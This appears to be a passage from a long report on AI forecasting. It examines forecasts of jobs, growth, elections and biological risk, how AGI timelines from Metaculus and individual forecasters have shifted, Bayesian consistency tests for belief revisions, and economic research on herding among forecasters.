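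Amodei seems to have been right about which workers would be affected first, but the 11% fall over 43 months is far from the half he described, though his forecast runs until 2030. McCrory's forecast can be checked sooner. In July 2026 he wrote that he didn't expect AI to make unemployment noticeably higher a year later.

The Forecasting Research Institute's LEAP panel took a middle position in late 2025, forecasting a lasting slump in junior hiring that would not deepen into a collapse. Only 7% of new hires at the 15 largest technology companies had a year's experience or less, compared with 15% in 2019 and 2023. The median expert expected that share to stay near 7%, reaching 7.8% in 2040, while superforecasters expected 10%.

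### Economic growth

The disagreement among economists about growth is much larger than their disagreement about jobs to date.

| Forecast | Made in | What it says | When anyone can check it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goldman Sachs | 2023 | AI adds about 1.5 percentage points a year to American productivity growth for ten years, once adoption is widespread | Ten years after widespread adoption |
| Daron Acemoglu | 2024 | AI raises productivity by at most 0.66% in total over ten years | Mid-2030s, and perhaps not even then |
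| Economists surveyed by Karger and colleagues | 2026 | Median growth of 2.5% a year | After 2030 |
| Dynan, Elmendorf and Sheiner | 2026 | Four scenarios, from a moderate boost to much faster growth with persistently high unemployment | Never, because the scenarios have no probabilities |

Acemoglu, who won the Nobel prize in economics in 2024, explains his figure step by step in *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI*. It refers to total factor productivity, the output an economy gets from a given amount of labour and capital. The gain is roughly the share of the economy's tasks that AI affects, multiplied by the average cost saving on those tasks:

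Productivity gain = share of tasks affected × average cost saving

"The Simple Macroeconomics of AI" (Acemoglu, 2024) treats about 20% of tasks as exposed to AI and assumes that automating them would be profitable in 23% of cases within ten years, which leaves 4.6% of all tasks. Experiments with early chatbots suggested labour savings of about 27%, or 14.4% of total cost, since labour is only part of the cost. Multiplying 4.6% by 14.4% gives an estimated gain in total factor productivity of 0.66% over ten years.

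Joseph Fuller of Harvard Business School and the consultancy Accenture estimate that AI can already automate or assist 41% of work tasks, according to the Harvard Gazette's *Why AI hasn’t triggered mass layoffs — yet* (2026). Putting 41% into Acemoglu's formula and keeping everything else the same raises the gain to about 1.4%, which is double his estimate but still small. For a large gain, the savings and the 23% would also have to rise a lot, which is possible because both come from studies of much weaker systems. The formula also leaves out new products and any speeding up of science, which are the main reasons others expect far more.

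Economists could eventually use national statistics to distinguish Goldman's forecast from Acemoglu's, but they could hardly distinguish Acemoglu's from no effect at all. If productivity growth varies randomly by about one percentage point from year to year, a ten-year average has a standard error of about 0.3 points. Goldman's predicted effect is nearly five times that size, while Acemoglu's, at less than 0.07 points a year, is about a fifth of it.

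Current figures are inconclusive about AI's economic effects. Economists at the Canadian bank RBC thought it too early to call AI a structural break, since productivity grew at an annual rate of 0.8% in the latest quarter, compared with more than 3% during the spread of computers and the internet. But Axios reports a productivity surge that Levanon credits mainly to white-collar industries, whose output kept growing while their employment fell by 1.9%. Output per worker would also rise if firms were just cutting workers they had over-hired in 2021. Some of AI's current effect on the economy comes from building it. The Los Angeles Times attributes recent growth in factory and construction jobs to AI investment, which would raise growth for a while even if the resulting systems disappointed users.

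### The 2024 elections

More than 60 countries held national elections in 2024. That January, the World Economic Forum's *Global Risks Report 2024*, based on a survey of about 1,500 experts, ranked misinformation and disinformation as the most severe global risk of the next two years. It drew particular attention to elections and AI. The same month, voters in New Hampshire received phone calls in which an AI imitation of Joe Biden's voice told them not to vote in the primary.

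Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan later examined 78 uses of AI in that year's elections that the magazine WIRED had collected. Half were not meant to deceive. Venezuelan journalists, for instance, used AI-generated presenters to protect themselves from the government. In the deceptive cases, they judged that people could have made something similar cheaply without AI. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, reported that AI content made up less than 1% of the election, political and social misinformation that its fact-checkers rated during the major elections.

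Both counts could be too low, because WIRED's list contains only cases that somebody noticed and Meta's covers only posts that fact-checkers reviewed. Even so, the flood that people had warned about would have been hard to miss. Neither count measured whether AI changed anyone's vote.

Forecasters were right about what AI would be able to do, and by 2024 anyone could make a convincing fake voice or photograph in minutes. But they wrongly assumed that the supply of fakes had been limiting political deception. If people mostly believe false stories because the stories suit their side, as Kapoor and Narayanan argue, better fakes add little. The 2024 evidence is a weaker guide to later elections, in which AI could hold long personal conversations with voters, because the 2024 counts were mainly of images, audio and video.

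### Biological risk

In biology, by contrast, forecasters underestimated AI progress. For a study published in 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 46 specialists in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters when AI would match a team of expert virologists on a test of practical laboratory problems. Most expected it after 2030. Tests in spring 2025 showed that OpenAI's o3 model had already done it. Epoch AI connects this with AI Digest's survey, whose respondents also doubted that AI would soon give beginners meaningful help in this field.

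That forecast was about an ability, and it was wrong in the same direction as most such forecasts. The specialists knew their own subject well but may not have followed how fast the models were improving. Superforecasters, who should have noticed the trend in other fields, did no better.

In the study, the median specialist put the yearly chance of a human-caused epidemic killing more than 100,000 people at 0.3%. The estimate rose to 1.5% if AI had the ability in question, but only to about 0.4% if there were also safeguards on the models and on suppliers of genetic material. Since AI already had that ability, specialists who stood by these answers should have been using one of the higher estimates.

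Events will do little to show whether the true risk is closer to 1.5% or 0.3% a year. The chance of ten years without such an epidemic is 86% at the higher figure and 97% at the lower, so a quiet decade would favour the lower figure by only 1.13 to 1. Doing well on a written test also doesn't show that a model can help someone succeed in a laboratory, just as beating radiologists on labelled X-rays didn't show that a model could work in their hospital. The study showed that the specialists had underestimated the models' abilities, but it didn't establish whether they had also underestimated the risk of an epidemic.

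### Why effects are harder to forecast

Adoption is the most obvious reason. A forecast about ability can be checked against the best system available, but AI's effects depend on how ordinary organisations use ordinary products. McCrory reports that one in five American companies uses AI in at least one part of its business, and two in five in the information sector. Only about a third of companies' experiments with AI succeed, according to Fuller, who blames poor data and untrained staff who treat it as a better search engine. Fuller expects this to improve as cheaper, more specialised AI agents arrive. If it does, the predicted job losses could still happen, but later than forecast. Douglas Elmendorf, a former director of the Congressional Budget Office and one of the economists behind the four scenarios, thinks the labour market's response so far is a very poor guide to the next five to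 15 years.

The data on effects are also worse. Epoch AI suggests that AI Digest's respondents did better on benchmarks partly because they had good figures to extrapolate, and few such figures exist for effects. There are contradictory findings even on a simple question, such as whether employers are advertising fewer entry-level jobs. The Harvard Gazette mentions counts of these advertisements that fell by up to 73% in four years. Burning Glass found that the entry-level share of advertisements was 3–8% below its recent average in industries that use a lot of AI. *New Data Challenges AI Job Loss Narrative* (2026), in the North Dallas Gazette, describes a University of Maryland study of 155 million advertisements, which found that the share was higher than in any of the previous eight years apart from the hiring boom after the pandemic. The studies use different definitions of "entry-level"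 and different starting years, and a forecaster could use any of them as the baseline.

Official figures are also revised after publication. In early December 2026, the government cut its estimate of September and October job growth by 78,000, more than the average monthly gain that year. Brookings' *Traditional labor market data isn't keeping up with jobs* says that jobs created by new technology are hard to capture in official statistics. Job losses in old occupations may therefore appear in the data before the gains in new ones.

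Averages can also hide effects on particular occupations. An analysis by the Yale Budget Lab and Brookings found that the mix of occupations in the American labour market stayed broadly stable for 33 months after ChatGPT's release. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites national studies from Denmark and the United States that found no clear link between AI and overall employment. It also cites a study that found writers' monthly earnings on one freelance platform fell by 5.2% within four months of ChatGPT's release, and another that found a 24% rise in demand for machine-learning programmers. Forecasts of no effect on overall employment and of fewer jobs for writers could therefore both have been right.

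Forecasts of job losses from AI are harder to check than forecasts of benchmark scores, because a lost job could be due to AI, interest rates or a bad year. A forecaster can be right that jobs will fall but wrong about why. Companies can add to the confusion by blaming AI for cuts they would have made anyway, which critics call "AI-washing".

Forecasts of effects can change the effects. Amodei said he was speaking out to get governments and companies to prepare, and if such a warning works, it will look wrong. Suppose a forecaster thinks some harm has a 40% chance if nobody acts and a 10% chance if people do, and that a warning has an even chance of making them act. The forecaster's overall estimate is then 25%. If the harm doesn't happen, that estimate gets a Brier score of 0.0625, while publishing only the 40% figure gets a worse score of 0.16. Forecasters should therefore publish both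 conditional probabilities, and graders should score the one whose condition came true.

This argument is also a convenient excuse, since anyone whose prediction of disaster fails can say the warning prevented it. It needs evidence that people acted and that their actions mattered. There is some evidence that people acted before the 2024 elections. American regulators declared AI-generated voices in unsolicited automated calls illegal that February, and OpenAI said that ChatGPT had refused more than 250,000 requests for images of candidates in the month before the presidential election. But if deception was already easy without AI, as Kapoor and Narayanan argue, these measures probably didn't prevent much. The argument is even weaker for unemployment. Amodei was still asking for measures such as wage insurance in June 2026, so they can't have kept the rate near 4%.

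Predictions of job losses can help cause them. By May 2025 Axios required its managers to explain why AI couldn't do a job before they could hire anyone for it, and it reported that other companies were pausing job listings while they waited to see what AI could do. Such companies hire fewer people because they expect AI to improve, even if it can't do the work yet. Hinton's remark could have had a similar effect. Tonie Reincke, a Texas radiologist, worries that talk of replacement discourages medical students from entering the field. If enough of them had listened in 2016, the number of radiologists would have fallen, the prediction would have seemed to come true, and patients would have waited longer for their scans.

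## How forecasts of the arrival of AGI have moved

Nobody can score a forecast of when AGI will arrive until AGI exists or the forecast's deadline passes. But many forecasters publish a new date every few months. Someone who weighs new information consistently will not revise their forecasts in certain patterns, so a record of revisions can reveal mistakes years before the outcome is known.

### Metaculus from 2020 to 2026

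In 2020 the median forecast on Metaculus put AGI about 50 years away. Within four years the average had fallen to about five years, according to 80,000 Hours. At the start of 2025 Metaculus users gave AGI a 25% chance of arriving by 2027 and a 50% chance by 2031. By February 2026 both dates had moved back two years, to 2029 and 2033. Those forecasts came before most of 2026's surprises, including the ones in mathematics.

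*Metaculus predicts weak AGI in 2 years and AGI in 10*, a forum post from early 2023, already implied the 2033 date in its title. The "weak AGI" in the title refers to a separate Metaculus question with easier conditions. Comparing an old forecast from one question with a new forecast from the other can suggest a shift of several years that never happened.

The definition of AGI also makes changes in the forecasts hard to interpret. The main question requires general robotic skills, which are lagging, so a user who became more pessimistic about robotics would forecast a later date even if they expected office work to be automated sooner. The question also doesn't require long stretches of independent work or original scientific ideas, so an AI could meet all four conditions and still be unable to do most remote jobs.

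Who is forecasting may affect the forecast as much as the news does. In 2022, 33 superforecasters from the XPT used the same definition and gave a 25% chance of AGI by 2048. A year later the Samotsvety group, also successful forecasters but much more interested in AI, gave about 28% by 2030. ChatGPT came out between the two forecasts, so the choice of people can't explain the whole gap. The Metaculus question also drew hundreds more responses between the end of 2024 and February 2026, and the newcomers may have thought differently from the earlier forecasters.

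### The same people, more than once

Following individuals avoids that problem. FutureSearch's *How long until AI automates all cognitive labor?* charts forecasts by 13 people, Metaculus and FutureSearch itself, which sells AI research tools. The chart includes only forecasters who gave at least two dated forecasts, with some statement of uncertainty, of roughly when AI could do most purely mental work better, faster and more cheaply than people.

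In 2023 and 2024 most of the forecasters moved their AGI dates earlier, though the AI researcher Tamay Besiroglu was an exception. During 2025 Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland, Dario Amodei, the forecaster Peter Wildeford and the Metaculus crowd moved their dates later, and only Benjamin Todd moved his earlier. In early 2026 all of the forecasters moved their dates earlier.

The chart is less precise than it looks. FutureSearch acknowledges that its definition fits some of the people on the chart only loosely, and that it rounded the forecasts to four points in time. Some changes shown in late 2025 happened in January 2026, when the direction of the changes reversed. The chart also doesn't count people who reconsidered and kept the same date among those who "changed", which partly explains the unanimity in early 2026.

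### Since April 2026

The table continues the story for four people. Their milestones differ, so only the change within each row means much.

| Forecaster | Milestone | Earlier view | Later view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daniel Kokotajlo | A company would rather lose its human programmers than its AI ones | Late 2029 | Mid-2028 (April 2026) |
| Eli Lifland | A company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best humans without AI | About 2030 | 2027 (November 2026) |
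| Dwarkesh Patel | AI matches the best human experts in every field | At least the better part of a decade away (early 2026) | By 2030, possibly 2027 (November 2026) |
| Ege Erdil | Full automation | 2045, for remote work only | 2040 (November 2026) |

Kokotajlo's figures come from the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). In August, the project's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* barely changed the dates. The project was somewhat more confident in them because extrapolating from METR's time horizons, from company revenue and from how much AI speeds up programmers gave similar answers. From then on, all its forecasts assumed that AI would advance as fast as is technically feasible, with no deliberate slowdown, which some of the forecasters had not assumed before.

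That confidence lasted less than three months. On 5 November METR published a report on the 11 weeks four of its researchers had spent inside Anthropic. The researchers estimated that AI was advancing there at about twice its historical rate (plausibly 1.3 to 3 times), and that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the speed-up. Five days later, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that they all expected AI to be able to take over AI research during 2027. Kokotajlo, who had the earliest dates of the group, had previously put the chance of this happening before 2029 at 50%.

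Few outsiders could check the evidence. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted the most important parts, saying they would help competitors. One sceptic complained that the report was "missing too much". Forecasters who moved their dates by years relied heavily on METR's judgment of data they had not seen.

Patel (2026), in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, gave broader reasons. Patel, who hosts a podcast on AI, cited the METR report and figures from the companies. For example, the OpenAI researchers who used AI coding most went from about $1,000 of it a day to over $7,000 within one summer. But the main reason was AI's results in mathematics. The philosopher Toby Ord had objected that AI proves theorems without asking powerful questions of its own. Patel replied that AI had solved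 a Millennium Prize Problem without that ability, and that AI research needs it even less, because companies care whether a new training method works, not whether it leads to a deeper theory. Some of these changes of mind are connected, as Patel thanks Thomas Larsen, one of Kokotajlo's colleagues, for help with the essay.

Erdil, now a researcher at Google DeepMind, changed his forecast much less in response to the same news. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), Erdil gives about a 20% chance that an explosion of AI progress will produce AI better than any human expert before 2029, and Kokotajlo gives more than 50%. They disagree about what happens once AI does the research but the supply of chips and real-world data stays fixed. Kokotajlo expects each improvement to make the next one easier for long enough to transform AI within months. Erdil thinks there isn't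 enough evidence that this feedback loop would get that far before fizzling out.

Other warnings can't go in the table because there is nothing to compare them with. Paul Christiano, a pioneer of methods for training AI on human feedback, expects much faster progress within a year or two (Christiano 2026, *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*). He had published little in recent years, so it's hard to say how much his view has changed.

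### Why the next change should be a surprise

FutureSearch's write-up of the chart ends with its author half-expecting to know which way the next revision will go. If that feeling is right, the author should revise now. A consistent forecaster's possible estimates after a crux question resolves average out at the present one, and the same is true of any other news:

Probability now = Σ (chance of each piece of news × probability after that news)

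The direction of a forecast's next change can still be predictable. Suppose someone is 99% sure who won an election and is about to open the newspaper. There is a 99% chance that they will become one percentage point more confident and a 1% chance that they will become 99 points less confident, so the expected change is zero.

That example comes from the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, who wrote in May 2023, soon after GPT-4 appeared, about people who grew more worried each time a better model came out. He asks readers to imagine being 80% sure that some future model will be frighteningly capable. If they would put the chance of catastrophe at 50% after seeing such a model and at 10% otherwise, their estimate today should already be 42%. Someone who expects such a model but says 10% today, then jumps to 50% on seeing it, has learned little about the world. Their estimate jumps because they had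 failed to imagine how they would react.

Carlsmith had made this mistake himself. He had published a 5% chance of catastrophe by 2070 and a 65% chance that sufficiently advanced AI would exist by then. Together these imply only about an 8% chance of catastrophe if such AI exists. On reflection, he expected that he would be far more frightened than that if he saw such machines.

Carlsmith was writing about danger, but the same reasoning applies to "AGI by 2040". The arithmetic also implies that nobody should think it more than 50% likely that their probability will ever double, or more than 10% likely that it will rise tenfold. Someone who gives AGI by 2040 a 20% chance must therefore think it at most 40% likely that they will ever raise that to 50%.

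Some steady drift is legitimate. In another of Carlsmith's examples, a person in a boat is 80% sure that there is a waterfall ahead, and thinks a waterfall would have a 10% chance of being big enough to kill them, so their risk of death is 8%. A mile on, there will be a sign if the river is safe. They should expect to see no sign, and then to raise their estimate to 10%. A jump to 50% would need some other explanation. Likewise, a person who thinks AGI is likely but probably harmless could grow slightly more worried every year without making a mistake.

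The rule identifies a conflict between a forecaster's current and later judgment, but not which one is wrong. A nervous flyer who knows they will overestimate the chance of a crash once on board shouldn't raise their estimate now to match. Carlsmith mostly trusts his later self, who will have seen more, but he calls this a judgment call. A critic who thinks that each new model causes a brief panic would trust the earlier estimate instead.

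### A test for a record of changes

A related rule turns this into a test that needs no outcomes. Augenblick and Rabin (2019), in *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating*, compare how much a forecaster's probability moves with how much certainty the forecaster gains. Movement is the sum of the squared changes. Uncertainty is *p*(1 − *p*), which is greatest at 50% and zero at 0% or 100%. For a consistent forecaster the two are equal on average:

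Average of Σ (change in *p*)² = average fall in *p*(1 − *p*)

If a probability goes from *p* to *p*′, movement minus the fall in uncertainty equals (2*p* − 1)(*p* − *p*′). A consistent forecaster's next probability equals the present one on average, so *p* − *p*′ averages zero, and so does the whole expression.

Suppose a forecaster's probability of AGI by 2040 goes from 20% to 50% and then to 80%. The movement is 0.3² + 0.3² = 0.18. Uncertainty is 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16 at the start and 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16 at the end. Because uncertainty hasn't fallen, all 0.18 of the movement is excess.

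One such path proves very little, because a perfectly consistent forecaster could produce it. For example, the forecaster might expect two pieces of news. The first has a 40% chance of raising the estimate to 50% and otherwise rules out AGI by 2040. If the estimate rises to 50%, the second has a 62.5% chance of raising it to 80% and otherwise rules out AGI by 2040.

| Path | Chance | Movement | Fall in uncertainty | Excess |
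|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% → 50% → 80% | 25% | 0.18 | 0 | +0.18 |
| 20% → 50% → 0% | 15% | 0.34 | 0.16 | +0.18 |
| 20% → 0% | 60% | 0.04 | 0.16 | −0.12 |
| Average | | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0 |

The forecaster ends up with excess movement 40% of the time without doing anything wrong. For a single record that starts at 20%, the simplest version of the test can reject consistency with 95% confidence only when total movement reaches 3.2, which is about 36 swings of 30 points each. Augenblick and Rabin derive tighter limits, but even those would be far above 0.18.

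The test works better when many forecasts are pooled. The two economists applied it to over 3,000 people who had forecast nearly 300 geopolitical events between 2011 and 2014, and found about 20% more movement than consistent forecasts would show. People who changed their forecasts a lot on one question tended to do so on others. Prices on a large sports-betting exchange, by contrast, passed the test. Some excess movement among AI forecasters therefore wouldn't show a problem specific to AI forecasting.

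The test can also barely detect the error that worries Carlsmith. If the forecaster moved from 20% to 80% in 60 steps of one percentage point, the movement would total only 0.006, although anyone watching could have predicted its direction. Augenblick and Rabin say that other tests are better at detecting a steady drift towards one answer. The obvious one checks whether a group's revisions average zero, but AI forecasters all react to the same news, so a year of their revisions amounts to little more than one observation.

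### Why dates slip by themselves

None of this works for a median date, which is what most forecasters publish. Suppose that at the start of 2026 someone thinks AGI has a 10% chance of arriving in each year if it hasn't come already. Their median is about 6.6 years away, in mid-2032. If 2026 passes without AGI and they learn nothing else, their median is still about 6.6 years away, so it moves to mid-2033. They have made no mistake, and at the start of 2026 they were 90% sure that their median would move this way.

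Their probability of AGI by the end of 2040 does follow the rule. It starts at 79.4%, and over the year there is a 90% chance that it falls to 77.1% and a 10% chance that it rises to 100% because AGI arrives, so its expected value stays at 79.4%.

Metaculus users' beliefs were close to this example. They gave a 25% chance by 2027 and 50% by 2031, which implies a chance of roughly 10% a year in between. The passage of time alone could therefore explain about one of the two years by which their median slipped between early 2025 and early 2026. It could also explain the small delays on FutureSearch's chart during 2025. In 2026, some people moved their dates earlier despite this drift. Uncertainty can also grow. A forecaster at the AI Futures Project expected another year of data to narrow the range of dates on average, but to widen it if dates slipped, because the remaining probability would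 spread over more distant years.

Switching to the mean date would in principle remove the drift, though the mean is infinite if there is any chance that AGI never arrives. The test still wouldn't work. Augenblick and Rabin show that a consistent person's average estimate of a quantity can swing back and forth by any amount, because an estimate, unlike a probability, has no fixed scale. A ten-year swing would be odd for someone who was sure of the decade, but not for someone whose range covered two centuries.

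### Bias, overreaction or learning

The fall in the forecast time to AGI from 50 years to five is the best evidence that forecasters tended to underestimate the pace of AI. Dates moved earlier in every group that 80,000 Hours reviewed, even though each year that passes without AGI should push them later. However, much of the fall may reflect a few big surprises, such as ChatGPT and GPT-4, and even good forecasters are sometimes surprised. Forecasters also spent 2025 moving their dates later, which they wouldn't have done if they always expected too little progress.

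A reversal like that is easier to explain if forecasters respond too strongly to the latest releases. FutureSearch names the three periods on its chart after the companies in the news. Dates moved earlier in the period named for OpenAI's ChatGPT, later in the one named for xAI, Meta and Google's Gemini, and earlier again in the one named for Anthropic. In *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals*, Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler (2021) found that people overreact to weak evidence and underreact to strong evidence, both in an experiment and in betting and financial markets. If AI forecasters do the same, they will change their dates too much after a routine release, and too little after a breakthrough, when they will have to catch up later. Some of the movement may be noise. A forecaster commenting on *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* summarized their position, checked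 the summary against their numbers, withdrew it and remarked that their views "aren't that stable on reflection".

The changes in forecasts in November 2026 look more like sound learning. *Quickly, There's No Time*, a review of the reactions by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, reports that Kokotajlo had given only about a 4% chance to the acceleration that followed. People at METR were surprised too. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz notes that Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher who studies the question closely, had expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 this year.

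Forecasters should change their forecasts after news this unlikely. Suppose a forecaster raised the probability that AI would take over AI research in 2027 from 20% to 55%. That change is consistent if the acceleration was about five times as likely in a world where the takeover was about to happen as in one where it wasn't. A ratio of five is plausible, but it is harder to defend when the finding has a range of 1.3 to 3 and its main evidence is redacted.

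Mowshowitz thinks that many people were instead correcting an earlier mistake. Anthropic and OpenAI had been saying for months that AI was speeding up their work, so in his view anyone who needed METR to confirm it had ignored good evidence. But companies have reasons to exaggerate, and outside confirmation is useful even when it is unsurprising. Mowshowitz also suspects that some people have now overcorrected, and puts the chance of AI taking over AI research in 2027 at somewhat under 50%.

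Forecast dates alone can't show whether forecasters were correcting late or learning from news. To tell, we would need forecasters to have recorded, before the news, their probabilities for a fixed event and how far each possible result would change them. Nobody seems to have published this before METR's report. Erdil and Kokotajlo have at least given probabilities for the same event and deadline. If the explosion comes before 2029, the result will favour Kokotajlo's forecast by at least 2.5 to 1; otherwise it will favour Erdil's by at least 1.6 to 1.

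## What herding is and how it is tested

Forecasters who read the same news often change their minds together, which looks much like copying. Economists have been trying to distinguish the two since the early 1990s. Most of their evidence comes from forecasts of company earnings, economic growth and exchange rates, which come due regularly and number in the many thousands. Their theories also show that copying can be sensible, and that some forecasters have good reason to deliberately differ from others.

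### Informational cascades

People may copy one another even when nobody's reputation is at stake. *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch, 1992) describes people who make the same decision one after another. Each has some private evidence and sees what the earlier people chose, but not why. An informational cascade begins when the earlier choices outweigh any private evidence the next person might have.

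Suppose Ana, Ben and Cleo decide in turn whether a new product will succeed. Success and failure start out equally likely, and each person's evidence is right 70% of the time. Ana follows her evidence and says yes. Ben can infer her evidence from her answer. If his evidence agrees with hers, he says yes too. If it doesn't, the two pieces of evidence cancel out and he tosses a coin. Cleo hears two yeses, but her own evidence says no.

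Ana and Ben would both say yes 59.5% of the time if the product is going to succeed, and 19.5% of the time if it isn't. Cleo would see contrary evidence 30% of the time before a success and 70% of the time before a failure. Together, these give a 57% chance of success, so she says yes despite her evidence. She would have said yes whatever she had seen, so the next person learns nothing from her answer and also says yes whatever they see. So does everyone after them, and their answers add no evidence.

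In the long run, people in a queue like this settle on the wrong answer about 25% of the time, only slightly better than Ana's 30% on her own. If 100 people had instead shown one another their evidence and gone with the majority, they would have been wrong less than once in 10,000 times. Cascades start quickly, and the chance that none has begun after ten people is below 0.1%.

Banerjee (1992), in *A Simple Model of Herd Behavior*, gives an example with 100 diners and two restaurants. At the outset, restaurant A has a 51% chance of being the better one. Ninety-nine diners have private information that B is better, but the one whose information favours A chooses first. The second diner's information cancels out the first's, so she goes by the 51% and chooses A. Her choice is sensible for her, but it hides her information from the diners behind her, and they all choose A too. Banerjee calls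 this a "herd externality" and shows that a group can do better if its first few members can't see each other's choices. Metaculus similarly hides its median at first.

Cascades break easily. In the product example, the shared belief in success never rises above about 75%, however many people say yes. If a newcomer's evidence is right 80% of the time and points to failure, they would put the chance of success at 43% and say no. Bikhchandani and colleagues use this fragility to explain why fashions and social attitudes can reverse suddenly after small shocks.

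Forecasters who publish probabilities are much less exposed to cascades. If Ana had given a number, she would have said 70%. Ben would then have said 84% if his evidence agreed with hers and 50% if it didn't, so Cleo would have known what both had seen. Chari and Kehoe (2003), in *Financial Crises as Herds*, discuss the same objection to herd models of investment, that herds disappear once investors choose how much to invest and not only whether to. In their model, herds return when investors can also choose when to act. Forecasters can usually choose when to publish, and those who wait to hear from others withhold their own evidence while they wait.

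Learning from other people can combine a group's information efficiently, lead the group into error or, in a cascade, stop the group from learning at all, according to *Information Cascades and Social Learning* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues, 2024), a review of 30 years of research on the subject.

### Protecting a reputation

Cleo said what she believed, but forecasters who worry about how they will look may say something they don't quite believe. In *Herd Behavior and Investment* (Scharfstein and Stein, 1990), managers imitate other managers' investments and ignore their own information because they care about their reputation with future employers. This is wasteful for society but can be rational for the managers.

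Lecture slides by Moreno de Barreda (2011), *Reputational Herding*, explain the key assumption that able people see parts of the same truth, while less able people see unrelated noise. Able people therefore tend to agree, even when they are wrong, so an employer may take agreement as a sign of ability.

Suppose half of all forecasters are able. The able ones all see the same evidence, which is right 70% of the time, and the others guess. An employer watches two forecasters and assumes both report honestly. The employer initially gives each a 50% chance of being able, and the table shows the estimate for one of them after the result is known.

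| | The other forecaster agreed | The other forecaster disagreed |
|---|---|---|
| This forecaster was right | 64% | 47% |
| This forecaster was wrong | 53% | 20% |

In both rows, agreeing with a colleague is better for a forecaster's standing than disagreeing. A forecaster who is wrong along with a colleague loses no standing, and one who is right alone loses a little, because two able people would have agreed. Anyone who hears a colleague's forecast first therefore has a reason to repeat it. Employers who understand this will give less credit for agreement. Forecasters then have no reason to distort their forecasts, though employers still learn less than they would if forecasters were fully honest.

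Scharfstein and Stein thought that herding of this kind required able people's evidence to be correlated. Ottaviani and Sørensen, in a comment on *Herd Behavior and Investment*, showed that in the same model, herding almost never requires this correlation. Even if able people's errors are unrelated, a forecaster who wants to look able should name the outcome most likely given everything known so far. If earlier forecasts point strongly one way, that can mean ignoring the forecaster's own private evidence.

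### Contests with one winner

Prizes for the single best forecast give forecasters a reason to differ from one another. Suppose ten forecasters compete to come closest to next year's economic growth. They all expect 3%, with a standard deviation of half a percentage point. If all ten say 3% and draw lots for the prize, each has a 10% chance of winning. If one of them says 3.5% instead, that person wins whenever growth exceeds 3.25%, which should happen 31% of the time. Saying 3.5% roughly triples that person's chance of winning, even though it doubles their average squared error.

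A proper scoring rule, such as the Brier score or the log score, encourages forecasters to report their true beliefs only if they care about the score itself. Forecasters who care only about having the best score can improve their chances of winning by exaggerating.

The same incentive exists in business. *Herding Behavior of Business Cycle Forecasters in Times of Economic Crises* (Rülke, Silgoner and Wörz, 2012) describes an earlier model with two kinds of customer. Regular customers buy from whoever has the best long-run record, and occasional customers buy from whoever did best last time. If most revenue comes from occasional customers, extreme forecasts are worth making, because a forecaster who is the only one to be right doesn't have to share those customers.

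Marinovic, Ottaviani and Sørensen (2011), in *Forecasters' Objectives and Strategies*, combine reputation, contests and bias in a single framework. In theory, forecasts bunch together when reputation matters more and scatter when the contest matters more, and forecasters are honest only if the two incentives happen to cancel out. So there is no general reason to expect forecasters to herd or not to herd.

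### Experiments on social influence

In an experiment, researchers can show other people's estimates to some participants but not to the rest. Lorenz and colleagues did this in 2011 with factual questions that participants answered several times. Seeing other people's estimates brought the answers closer together and made participants more confident, but it didn't make the group more accurate.

The five ClerkBench forecasts show how this can happen. They were 40, 48, 55, 60 and 85, and the result was 68. If everyone moves halfway towards the mean of 57.6, the gap between the lowest and highest forecasts falls from 45 points to 22.5. The average error falls from 17.2 points to 11.7, and four of the five forecasts get closer to the result. But the mean is still 57.6, which is 10.4 points too low.

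The mean improves only if the people who started nearer the truth move less than the others. In a 2017 experiment, Becker and colleagues found that this happened in networks where everyone had equal influence. In networks with one person at the centre, the group moved towards that person's estimate, so its accuracy depended on whether that person was right. If the other four ClerkBench forecasters move halfway towards the one who said 85, the mean rises to 71.3 and its error shrinks to 3.3 points. If they move halfway towards the one who said 40, the mean falls to 48.8 and its error grows to 19.2.

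Almaatouq, Rahimian and colleagues (2022), in *The distribution of initial estimates moderates the effect of social influence*, reanalysed four experiments with 2,885 people and found that the effect of a centralised network also depends on how the first estimates are distributed. This may explain why earlier studies contradicted one another.

A group's initial estimates matter most when its members share a bias. According to *Improving Collective Estimations Using Resistance to Social Influence*, people in such a group move towards the most common answers and end up clustered more tightly around the wrong value. To correct for this, the paper proposes accounting for how strongly each person resists influence. *Accuracy-Risk Trade-Off Due to Social Learning in Crowd-Sourced Financial Predictions* cites evidence that people made their predictions worse after seeing how confident others were,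 but also that some groups whose members learned from one another beat their best individual members.

These experiments are a limited guide to professional forecasting because the participants mostly exchanged numbers without explanation, whereas professionals can also give reasons, which others can check.

### Comparing the spread with the error

Outside the laboratory, researchers can't see what forecasters privately believe, so they look for signs of copying in published forecasts. One method compares how much the forecasts differ from one another with how far they are from the actual outcome.

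Guedj and Bouchaud, in *Experts' earning forecasts*, compared analysts' errors with the spread between their forecasts, using forecasts of company earnings from 1987 to 2004 for about 2,800 companies in America, continental Europe, Britain and Japan. The typical error was three to ten times the typical spread. The researchers argued that analysts working rationally from their own information would show a spread about as large as their error, so only copying could explain the gap. A year ahead, the analysts did no better than repeating the previous year's earnings, so their agreement didn't reflect great skill.

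Gualdi and De Martino (2009), in *How does informational heterogeneity affect the quality of forecasts?*, also take a ratio of about 1 as normal for independent forecasters. They simulated 1,000 forecasters who could either use their own information or average it with that of up to ten peers. Over time, the forecasters learned which worked better. When the quality of information varied most between forecasters, the ratio rose to about 5, similar to the ratio in real markets. Copying can therefore produce a high ratio, but other things can too.

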